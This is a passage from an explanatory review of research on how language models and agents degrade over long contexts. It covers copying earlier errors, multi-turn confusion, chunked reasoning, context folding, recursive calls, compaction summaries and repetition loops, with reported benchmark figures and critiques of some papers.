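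Larger models largely overcame the loss of accuracy over long histories, but not the effect of earlier errors. With an error-free history, three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy still dropped steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at this, which may also lead them to pick up a pattern of mistakes.

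The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures of AI agents. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, resembled it, as did 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household game. These are rough estimates, since it is often debatable whether a step was wrong and whether an earlier mistake caused it.

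### Reasoning, self-checks and shorter histories

Reasoning models did not show the effect in this task. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each reply, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier reply was wrong. Gemma 3 models, which are not reasoning models, still got worse as the number of errors grew, even when asked to think step by step. That experiment was less clean, though, because the researchers had to write artificial reasoning for every earlier turn.

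Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving the task rather than for continuing the text plausibly. Second, the system deleted the Qwen3 models' reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn began with fresh reasoning. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier replies. They presumably added up the numbers from the beginning, which they could do because the dictionary and all the user's words were still in the context and correct.

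Earlier reasoning can pass on errors, but deleting it can also do harm, because the model may need it to keep track of its work. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had GPT-OSS-120B compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit code, through 196 dependent tool calls. The model had to carry four numbers from one call to the next. With its reasoning kept in the context, it returned the correct code in 21 of the 34 runs that one provider's system completed. When they removed the reasoning, the success rate fell sharply. Putting the same words into the model's visible replies did not help, and the model usually failed within the first 24 calls.

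Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total in each turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step improved in the early turns, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Gemma 3 12B did better when a sliding window limited its context to the most recent turns, and the shorter the window, the better it did. A short window suits a running sum, where the next total depends only on the last total and the new word, but it would fail on a task that requires a fact from 50 turns ago.

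Majority voting helped only slightly. It was far less accurate than step-by-step reasoning, although the replies sampled in each turn used as many tokens as the reasoning would have. All the samples in a turn share the same history, so errors in it can bias them all in the same way.

### How many steps in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six words. With reasoning, the limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,800 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one in 1,900.

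These figures are from 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models. Later tests use different tasks, so their step counts are not comparable with these. Each of the 196 calls in Pai and Xian's experiment, for example, involves much more work than adding a number. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test of agents on long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. Its efficiency score barely changed, so there was no sign that it got worse in the second hundred steps.

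Adding up a list of numbers is easier than most long tasks because the order does not matter, and a model can add parts of the list separately. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices, where order does matter. Without reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices, but reasoning again helped a great deal.

### Pigeonholing: copying a particular mistake

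In the running-sum experiment, errors in general made further errors more likely. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (*Pigeonholing*, 2026) tested whether models repeat a particular wrong answer. They asked a question, inserted a wrong answer as if the model had given it, and asked the same question again, up to ten times. In another version, the user suggested the wrong answer. Nobody told the model that the answer was wrong. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

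Three of the small models answered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. The next table shows their average accuracy.

| Model | No wrong answer in context | After one | After the same one five times | After the user suggests one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 15.7% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 49.3% | 50.0% |

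The drop depended heavily on the questions. After five repetitions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 95.2% on school science questions, but from 40.9% to 15.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. A score so far below that suggests that inserting an answer made the model more likely to choose it.

The models' wrong answers support this. Nam and colleagues counted how many of the wrong answers that each of the seven small models gave on GPQA matched the inserted one. Each question has three wrong options, so about a third would match if the inserted answer had no influence. After two repetitions, 45% to 87% matched, depending on the model. After ten, 75% to 99% did. The researchers had picked the inserted answers at random from the wrong options, so these were not mistakes that the models were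 especially likely to make.

Nam and colleagues report that the three commercial models' scores fell by an average of 38% in mathematics and 40% in programming, relative to their original scores. The drops varied widely. On 43 problems about geometric shapes, two repetitions of a wrong answer reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 45.6% to 16.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 64.9% to 38.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's only from 84.6% to 79.3%. Claude's accuracy fell further, to 68.6%, when the user suggested the wrong answer. The programming test used only problems that each model had failed at first, so the models were already weak on them.

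The paper concludes that being able to answer a question correctly does little to protect a model from a wrong answer in its context. This fits the small models, whose accuracy on a GPQA question with the wrong answer in context was only weakly to moderately related to their accuracy without it. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlations on the geometry problems were between 0.52 and 0.74, so these two models mostly still solved the problems they reliably solved without the wrong answer.

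### How context narrows a model's answers

Nam and colleagues also sampled 50 answers to each of 50 GPQA questions and computed the entropy of each question's answers in bits, which ranges from 0 to 2 for four options. For Gemma 2 9B, the average fell from 0.86 with no inserted answer to 0.46 after two repetitions, 0.20 after five and 0 after ten, when all 50 samples agreed on every question. Llama 3.1 8B's answers stayed more varied. Their average entropy fell from 1.16 to 0.48 after ten repetitions, equivalent to a drop from about 2.2 effective options to 1.4.

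This is the most direct evidence that context can cause mode collapse. A few lines of text made repeated samples nearly identical, with no change to the models' weights. Inserting a correct answer had much the same effect on entropy. The models settled on the answer in the context, whether or not it was right.

The same happened with methods of solving a problem. In one programming task, the model has to decide whether one swap can put the letters a, b and c in order. At first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted the letters that were out of place and wrote 13 different programs in 50 attempts. The researchers then inserted a correct but clumsy solution, a table of all six possible orders, into the context five times as if Claude had written it. Claude copied this approach in all 50 attempts and wrote the same program each time. The test had only five problems, and the other models' results varied.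 After a user suggested a solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro still wrote 50 different programs for each problem, although even minor differences in wording made programs count as different.

Replies to open-ended questions from real users also became less varied. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different replies in 50 attempts, but only 8 when its context contained one of its own replies five times. GPT-4.1's average fell only from 48 to 46.

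A developer who asks a model to try again in the same conversation may get the same answer, while a new conversation would restore the model's original variety of answers.

### Getting lost in conversation

Models also mislead themselves in ordinary conversations, where no one has inserted an answer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or solving word problems, into pieces that a simulated user gives over several turns. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. The user says only in later turns that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers too early has to guess the missing details.

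Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the model received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the full instruction at once. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces together in one message, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause of the drop. The scoring was lenient, because a conversation counted as a success as soon as the model gave a correct answer, even after several wrong ones.

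Most of the drop in scores came from inconsistency between runs. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile of scores) with bad ones (the 10th percentile). Scores in good runs fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So models could often still do the task, but a bad start made failure much more likely. Even with the temperature set to zero for both the model and the simulated user, the gap was around 30 points.

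The models often proposed a full solution too early, filled in missing details with assumptions and then relied on that solution when the real details arrived. In a further test, the user repeated every piece of the instruction in one message at the end of the conversation. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it received the same pieces without the preceding conversation. The earlier turns reduced performance even when the last message contained everything the model needed.

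OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, kept only 64% and 61% of their single-turn performance in multi-turn conversations, about the same as non-reasoning models. Their replies were on average a third longer than the other models', which may have led them to make more unfounded assumptions.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the cause is a misunderstanding of what the user wants rather than a lack of ability. This explanation fits the small loss in good runs. It is also compatible with self-conditioning, since a model that misreads a vague request and answers it has put a wrong answer into its own context. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, provide further evidence that models have the ability. Without using a stronger model as a teacher, they trained models with 3 to 14 billion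 parameters to respond to an instruction spread over several turns as they would to the same instruction in one message. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

### When reasoning helps and when it does not

The finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning thus seems to conflict with the results for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and with the experiments where reasoning models did worse when they had to continue from a failed beginning. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain this, because it found a large effect in reasoning models from the same Qwen3 family.

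They gave reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check each solution before writing a new one. The next table shows accuracy on 21 problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics tournament. These problems were chosen because other models solved them only some of the time.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
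| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 34.2% | 32.7% |

In the running-sum task, a model could ignore its earlier replies and work out the total from the user's words. Here it had to read a complete attempt at the same problem, and ideas from that attempt could enter its new reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this in the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it, even though the model was meant to produce something new.

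Most models still did much worse with a wrong draft, even when the prompt said it was wrong and warned against copying its answer. When GPT-OSS-20B itself correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it solved only 33.9% of the tournament problems. Two of Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered in such cases and sometimes did better than without a draft. The comparison is not exact, because these attempts may have involved easier or harder problems than average, but it shows that finding an error and avoiding its influence are different abilities.

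The effect can build up when a model repeatedly revises its own work. When Cheng and colleagues kept asking GPT-OSS-20B to improve its latest solution, its accuracy gradually fell. Majority voting over independent solutions from the same model steadily improved accuracy.

Errors are harder to avoid within a single chain than in either of these experiments, because the model is building on its earlier steps and ignoring them would mean starting again. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) cut chains about every 1,000 tokens and measured how often a 7-billion-parameter distilled model succeeded from each point. The success rate generally rose, with some setbacks, in chains that ended correctly, but it fluctuated and stayed low in chains that failed.

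Models may also fail to notice that their own reasoning has gone wrong. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open-weight models that had not been trained for long reasoning. The models seldom corrected errors in their own reasoning, and they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was. They rarely raised doubts unprompted, but inserting a statement of low confidence into their reasoning steered them away from wrong paths.

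Errors in a chain of reasoning probably do less damage when the model can easily work out the answer again, as DeepSeek-R1 models seem to have done on grade-school problems. Reworking the answer is much harder for a competition problem after thousands of tokens.

### Training on contexts that contain errors

If models copy mistakes because their training gave them little reason not to, training on contexts with mistakes should help. Nam and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the prompts during RLVR and rewarded the model only for answering correctly. They trained three small models on school science questions or on questions about what people think and feel, then tested them on these and other benchmarks. Accuracy was 43% higher in relative terms than with ordinary RLVR when the context contained mistakes presented as the model's own earlier answers, and 60% higher when a user suggested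 the wrong answer.

The improvement varied by model and benchmark. With three earlier mistakes in the context, Gemma 2 2B averaged 46.4% on three science and knowledge benchmarks, compared with 28.8% after ordinary RLVR. Qwen3-4B did not improve on these benchmarks (58.4% against 58.6%), but it rose from 47.3% to 65.2% on the social benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR barely helped Qwen3-4B in either area, so rewarding correct answers is not enough to teach a model to resist mistakes in its context.

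Some of the gain may come from a shortcut. If every answer inserted during training is wrong, a model can learn to avoid whatever answer it sees, and it would then do badly when the earlier answer was right. After the training, Gemma 2 2B scored 14.1% on GPQA without an inserted answer, but 33.8% when a wrong answer appeared three times in the context. Ruling out that answer and guessing among the other three options would give 33%.

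The training also did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes. When Qwen3-4B made three attempts at each GPQA question, with its earlier answers in the context, it scored 54.0% both before and after the training. Nam and colleagues point out that a model may fail such a question because it cannot solve it, and learning to ignore earlier answers does not change that.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with an incorrect draft and half with a correct one, which reduced the risk of a shortcut. The model learned to reuse a draft it judged correct and to start afresh, without referring to the draft, when it found an error. On ten hard problems from AIME 2024, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it scored without a draft before fine-tuning. On the tournament problems, its accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 27.8%.

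Despite the correct examples, the model used correct drafts less after training than before. Kim and colleagues had found the same side effect when they trained a model on the beginnings of failed chains.

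## Discarding, summarising and dividing the context

Old text takes up room in the context and can carry errors forward, so a program can keep less of it. The sliding window that helped Gemma 3 12B with a running sum is the simplest method, because it just drops the oldest text. Other methods carry over a short extract, replace finished work with a summary, or give each part of a task its own context. These methods can greatly reduce the computation needed for long reasoning. Their effect on accuracy depends on whether the model still needed the removed text and whether that text contained the mistake.

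### What a long chain costs

With full attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier token in its context. A single chain of n tokens therefore takes on the order of n² comparisons. If a program cuts the chain into n/c chunks of c tokens and clears the context after each one, every chunk takes on the order of c² comparisons, and the total is

(n/c) × c² = n × c

Dividing a context of n = 96,000 tokens into chunks of c = 8,000 reduces the number of comparisons from about 9.2 billion to 0.8 billion. Memory use also falls, because the system only has to store intermediate results for the current chunk.

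Dividing the chain saves less computation in practice. Each chunk has to begin with some text from the previous one, which the model must process again. If half of each chunk repeats the end of the last, the chain needs 23 chunks instead of 12, and the saving drops to about sixfold. Much of a network's computation is also unrelated to attention and grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so dividing the chain doesn't reduce it.

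### Reasoning in fixed-size chunks

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, use this layout in a method called Delethink:

1. The model reads the question and writes up to 8,000 tokens.
2. If it has not finished, the program clears the context. The new prompt consists of the question, the first 100 or so tokens of the first chunk (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens the model wrote.
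3. The model writes up to 4,000 more tokens, and the program returns to step 2 until the model finishes or runs out of chunks.

Five chunks allow 24,000 tokens of reasoning. The program decides where to cut, and the model can influence what is kept only by writing it near the end of a chunk. Reinforcement learning encourages this, because a chain that loses a needed result is less likely to be rewarded.

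The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 in this way and compared it with the same model trained on unbroken chains of up to 24,000 tokens. Delethink scored higher on three sets of competition problems and about the same or slightly better on science questions and programming. When the researchers raised the limit to 128,000 tokens without further training, Delethink kept improving, while the ordinary model levelled off near the length it was trained on. They suggest that a model working in chunks ends its answer less often because it seems to have plenty of room left, which may explain part of this difference.

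"The Markovian Thinker" estimates that training with Delethink on chains averaging 96,000 tokens would take 7 months on one Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 27 months for unbroken chains. At a million tokens, Delethink needs 17 times fewer operations. Below about 32,000 tokens, it can be slower.

Larger models can work in chunks without being trained to do so. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B matched or came close to their usual accuracy with chunks of 16,000 tokens, but did less well with chunks of 8,000. Aghajohari and colleagues also tried to break the method with crosswords, where the model has to remember the words it has already filled in. It did about as well as ordinary reasoning on 7 × 7 grids, but worse on 14 × 14 grids. The method suits problems whose current state can be described in a few thousand tokens, as is often the case in a mathematical argument.

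Delethink does little to correct a false assumption the model has committed to. If the model keeps using the assumption, it will appear in the last 4,000 tokens that Delethink keeps, and if it was in the opening plan, it stays in the prompt permanently. Restarting from before the mistake removes it deliberately, whereas Delethink removes it only if it happens to be confined to the discarded text.

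*InftyThink* replaced the verbatim extract with a summary, written in a fixed style that the model learned from prepared examples. In its successor, *InftyThink+* (2026), the model decides when to summarise and what to preserve, and reinforcement learning rewards the whole sequence of chunks. *InftyThink+* raised the same 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 21% and was faster than ordinary long reasoning.

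### Folding finished subtasks

An AI agent's context fills up mostly with search results, files and error messages, many of which matter only for one subtask. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the agent two extra actions. "Branch" starts a subtask with its own instructions, and "return" ends it with a short message about the outcome. The program then deletes everything between the two actions from the context but keeps the message. The agent decides what to hand to a branch and what to report back, but it cannot open a branch inside another.

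Rewarding only the final result did not teach this well. Agents did token-heavy work in the main thread, or failed to return to it after finishing a subtask. The researchers therefore penalised agents for filling more than half of the main context, for failed tool calls, and for straying from the subtask, with GPT-5-nano judging whether they had strayed.

They tested a 36-billion-parameter model on 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching a collection of documents, and on 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The next table shows the results after reinforcement learning.

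| Agent | Context at any one time | Research | Software | Tool calls, research / software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 48.0% | 5.5 / 27.8 |
| Keeps everything | 327,000 tokens | 54.0% | 57.4% | 10.2 / 55.4 |
| Summarises when full | 32,000 tokens | 52.7% | 55.0% | 18.0 / 74.9 |
| Folds, rewarded for results only | 32,000 tokens | 56.7% | 56.4% | 16.0 / 79.5 |
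| Folds, with the penalties | 32,000 tokens | 62.0% | 58.0% | 19.2 / 96.5 |

The folding agent did at least as well as an agent with ten times its context. In software, its lead over the long-context agent was three problems out of 500, so the benefit there is the smaller context. With the same reward, folding beat summarising by 4.0 points in research and 1.4 in software, and the rest of its lead over summarising came from the penalties. The folding agent also made almost twice as many tool calls as the long-context agent, so some of its gain in research may come from searching more.

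Training a model to manage its own context is difficult for two further reasons. First, as *RECAP* (2026) points out, the final reward is based on the whole run, although the effect of any one summary depends on many later actions and perhaps on later summaries. Second, a summary changes what the model sees next, so every update to the model also changes the inputs it is learning from. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) stabilises training by calculating separate losses for summaries and actions and by penalising differences between the model's behaviour with the folded and the full context. It also trains on selected segments only, and reports a 5.19-fold speedup.

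### Letting a model call itself

Folding shrinks the history but still requires the user's input to fit into the context. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) removes this restriction by storing the input as a variable in a Python session. The main model sees only the input's length, a short extract from its beginning and instructions for accessing the rest. It then writes code that reads parts of the input, splits them up, calls a language model on each part, if necessary in a loop, and stores the results in other variables. Only a short piece of what the code prints enters the main model's context. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than the model could write in one response.

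The researchers compared this with GPT-5 alone, with an agent that summarised the input as it read, and with the coding agent OpenCode, which had the input in a file. In OOLONG, the model must classify nearly every line of the input and count the results, and in OOLONG-Pairs it must consider nearly every pair of lines. The table gives scores out of 100 and, where available, the average cost per task.

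| Method | Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Summarising agent | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode with a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
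| Recursive, up to three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On the first two tasks, OpenCode did slightly better than the recursive model, so most of the gain there comes from keeping the input out of the context. Recursion accounted for the gain on OOLONG-Pairs, which fits easily into GPT-5's window but requires far too many comparisons for one pass.

The comparison with summarising is somewhat unfair because the summarising agent used the much smaller GPT-5-nano to write its summaries, to save money. In the same tests with the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder, one level of recursion scored only 4 to 7 points higher than summarising on the first three tasks. On OOLONG-Pairs, it scored 23.1, while summarising scored 0.3.

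Deeper recursion hurt Qwen3-Coder on some tasks. Its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its frequent syntax errors spreading through nested calls. Costs also varied widely. The median run was cheaper than a direct call to GPT-5, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer made the average higher.

The method can also divide up reasoning when the input is short. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many interdependent parts, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 50.6%. But the gains were in chess (36.6% to 93.0%) and logic (53.6% to 86.7%), while mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints on how to split up the problems raised mathematics to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. The model's choice of how to divide a problem is therefore also an early commitment. Zhang and colleagues found that models often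 recover from a bad first division, but that it still affects the result.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) builds the same idea into the text a model generates, without Python. A "call" marker pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only a subquestion. A "return" marker closes the new context and adds the answer to the paused one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also studies this design. This design protects against earlier errors better than Context-Folding, where each branch can still read the main thread, but a subquestion can still contain the false assumption that led the model to ask it.

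### Compaction and memory in current products

Commercial systems mostly use compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine in long tasks and says that agent systems trigger it well before the window is full. It largely replaced simpler rules, such as deleting the oldest messages, which fail when an old detail turns out to matter.

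Anthropic's *Compaction* documents a version from January 2026. By default, compaction starts when the input passes 150,000 tokens, or 15% of a million-token window. Claude then writes a summary, and the system drops everything before it. Claude's default instructions are to include anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and developers can replace them with their own.

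AWS's *Compaction* lists a second, independent mechanism, from September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, this mechanism can keep recent turns word for word and prepare the summary in the background. Developers can also use their own code to decide when to summarise, for example after a certain number of customer-service tickets, as an Anthropic tutorial shows. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a separate feature that deletes old tool results or reasoning without summarising them.

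In OpenAI's version, the developer sets the threshold and receives an encrypted item that carries the earlier state and reasoning forward. OpenAI says this item is not meant for people to interpret, so a developer cannot check it for mistakes the model has carried over. With Claude, the developer can read and edit the summary.

A memory tool lets the model save notes outside the context and read them later. The evaluation software of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, can warn a model to save what it needs before a summary replaces the conversation, but the model still has to predict what it will need.

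### What a summary loses

*KVMem* (2026) states formally that no summary can keep everything. If C is the compaction function, there are two different histories H₁ and H₂ for which C(H₁) = C(H₂), and an agent that has only the summary cannot answer a question that depends on the difference between them. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records coin tosses. A summary of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b histories, so it can record at most b tosses exactly. The paper proposes keeping the full history outside the context and searching it when necessary, much as a recursive model does with its input.

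In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and stopped a successful run of each a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then compressed the history to about 10% of its length. The same agent continued from the summary, with only as many further actions as the successful run had needed. On average it completed 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, it completed 68.5%.

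The conditions were strict, as developers often allow longer summaries and more steps. The summaries may also not have caused every failure, because an agent that succeeds three times may fail on a fourth attempt even with its full history. Later summaries did more damage in web research, where success fell from 52.9% at the first cut to 34.6% at the last. In programming, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. Much of a programming agent's progress is in the files, which compaction does not change, whereas a research agent's findings exist only in the context. Given the partly edited files but no summary, the agent still solved 71.9% of the programming tasks at the last cut, compared with 15.6% when it started again from the original files with the same number of actions left.

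Some summaries left out facts or progress, and the agent then repeated work until it ran out of actions. Others turned tentative evidence into a conclusion, and the agent stopped too early. The second failure is harder for a model to recover from than ordinary forgetting, because the summary keeps the mistaken conclusion and deletes the evidence that could have shown that it was wrong.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found the same problem with plans. Most of the 29 compaction prompts it examined from widely used agent systems, including Anthropic's standard prompt, call for decisions and next steps. Much of the resulting text was not based on anything the agent had observed, yet after compaction the agent could not tell its own plans from established facts. In most failed runs, the agent followed a specific entry in the summary. The paper proposes splitting each summary into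 entries, comparing them with the original tool outputs, and removing those that contain only plans, decisions or interpretations. An entry also passes if it comes from the previous summary, so a false claim that passes one check may pass later ones too.

Summarising recent events can also weaken or distort their effect on an agent's next action. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found this for events that should have changed the agent's course, by sampling its next action 24 times with the events in their original form and 24 times after they had been summarised. The experiments do not fully separate missing information from information that the agent had but did not use. Keeping the latest turns verbatim should help in either case, and *CompactionRL* (2026) does this and also trains the model to write better summaries.

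### Whether resets prevent exponential decay

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, argues that dividing a long chain is a necessity, because a single run loses its "decision advantage" exponentially. Let ρ be how much better than chance an ideal observer could tell from the model's current state whether the target conclusion is true, with 1 for certainty and 0 for a guess. Suppose that each step shrinks the difference between the states the model would be in if the conclusion were true and if it were false, by a factor η below 1. After L steps,

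ρ(L) ≤ ρ(0) × η^L

and the advantage falls below a chosen threshold τ after at most

L* = ln(ρ(0)/τ) / (−ln η)

steps. With η = 0.99, a starting advantage of 1 and a threshold of 0.1, L* is 229. Liao concludes that reasoning must consist of segments shorter than L*, with a reset after each.

The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on the shrinking, which Liao assumes and does not derive. The assumption fails for ordinary autoregressive generation within the context window, where the state is the whole text so far and a new token only adds to it. Two texts that differ now will still differ after the next token, so η is 1 and the formula predicts no decay. The question also stays in the context, and an ideal observer could work out the answer to a mathematics problem from the question alone. ρ does not measure real models' failure to use what is in their context.

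The assumption is more plausible when the state is limited, as it is with a sliding window, a 4,000-token extract or a summary. In that case, though, the resets themselves lose information. Passing a shortened state to the next segment cannot add anything about the right answer. LeCun's formula leads to the same conclusion, since n/c segments of c tokens succeed with probability

((1 − e)^c)^(n/c) = (1 − e)^n

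exactly as an undivided chain does. Segments help if a shorter context lowers the error rate e, or if something outside the chain checks each segment so that the model can repeat a failed one.

Liao's experiments build in help of this kind. Two of them are simulations that don't involve a language model. In one, an agent has to guess a sequence of actions and learns only at the end whether all of them were right. With four possible actions and 20 steps, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences. If a landmark after every four actions confirms that they were right, the agent has to search only five sets of 256 sequences. Dividing the sequence without landmarks would give the agent no new information. In the other simulation, random noise pushes an agent backwards along a line and periodic resets correct the drift.

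The third experiment used Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o to explore a text-based game. Agents with resets visited more places and backtracked less, but they also followed a rule against repeating moves within a segment. The program reused the model's earlier choice whenever an agent returned to the same room with the same options, so an agent without the rule could easily keep repeating the same route, however short its chain was.

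Delethink is a better test, because it resets the context without checking anything. If resets alone prevented an exponential loss, reasoning in chunks should have become far more accurate than reasoning without them as chains grew longer. Qwen3-30B-A3B had nearly the same accuracy with 16,000-token chunks as without chunks.

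## Why models get stuck repeating themselves within one chain

Some chains fail because the model gets stuck in a loop, often until it runs out of tokens, whereas a model on a wrong path usually keeps writing something new. In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues called this problem "neural text degeneration" and showed that low-temperature sampling can produce bland, repetitive text. Repetition became rarer as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, whose training chains contain a lot of restating and backtracking.

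### A looping chain

Pipis and colleagues gave OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open-weight reasoning model, a competition problem and used greedy decoding. The task is to pair the letters A to L at random, write each pair as a word in alphabetical order, list the six words alphabetically, and find the probability that the last word contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings. It then kept explaining that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order, with brief restatements of the goal in between, until the end of the chain. It never reached the useful observation that no pair may consist of two letters from H to L.

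The researchers count a chain as looping if it contains the same string of 30 tokens at least 20 times. A looser rule would also count chains that only reuse a formula. The next table shows how often models looped with greedy decoding on AIME 2024 and 2025, with up to 30,000 tokens per chain. The OpenThinker3 models were trained on chains generated by QwQ-32B.

| Model | Parameters | Looping chains |
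|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 4% |

Pipis and colleagues see errors in learning as a key cause of looping, because a student that had learned QwQ-32B's behaviour perfectly would loop as rarely as QwQ-32B does. Training evidently matters as well as size, since the two smallest models differ by 46 points. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* also found fewer loops in larger models. It used a broader definition, in which a chain loops if it keeps returning to steps the model has already found to be wrong.

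Harder problems usually cause more looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its chains on the 20 hardest problems and in 13% on the 20 easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception. They often found the answer to an easy problem and then wrote over and over that they were about to present it.

### When the useful step is hard to find

Pipis and colleagues explain loops like the one in the letter problem with a simple calculation. Suppose that at some point the training chains repeat something easy with probability p and take a useful step with probability 1 − p. The right step differs from problem to problem, and the model cannot tell it apart from n − 1 others that look similar. Let q₀ be the probability the model gives to repeating, and q₁ to qₙ the probabilities it gives to the n candidate steps. Training then minimises

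−p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ)

and the minimum is at q₀ = p, with (1 − p)/n for each candidate.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, repeating has a probability of 0.3 and each of the five candidate steps has a probability of 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore selects the repetition, although the training chains moved forward 70% of the time. If the repetition leads back to the same choice, the model repeats again. With p = 0.3, three candidates are enough to cause this.

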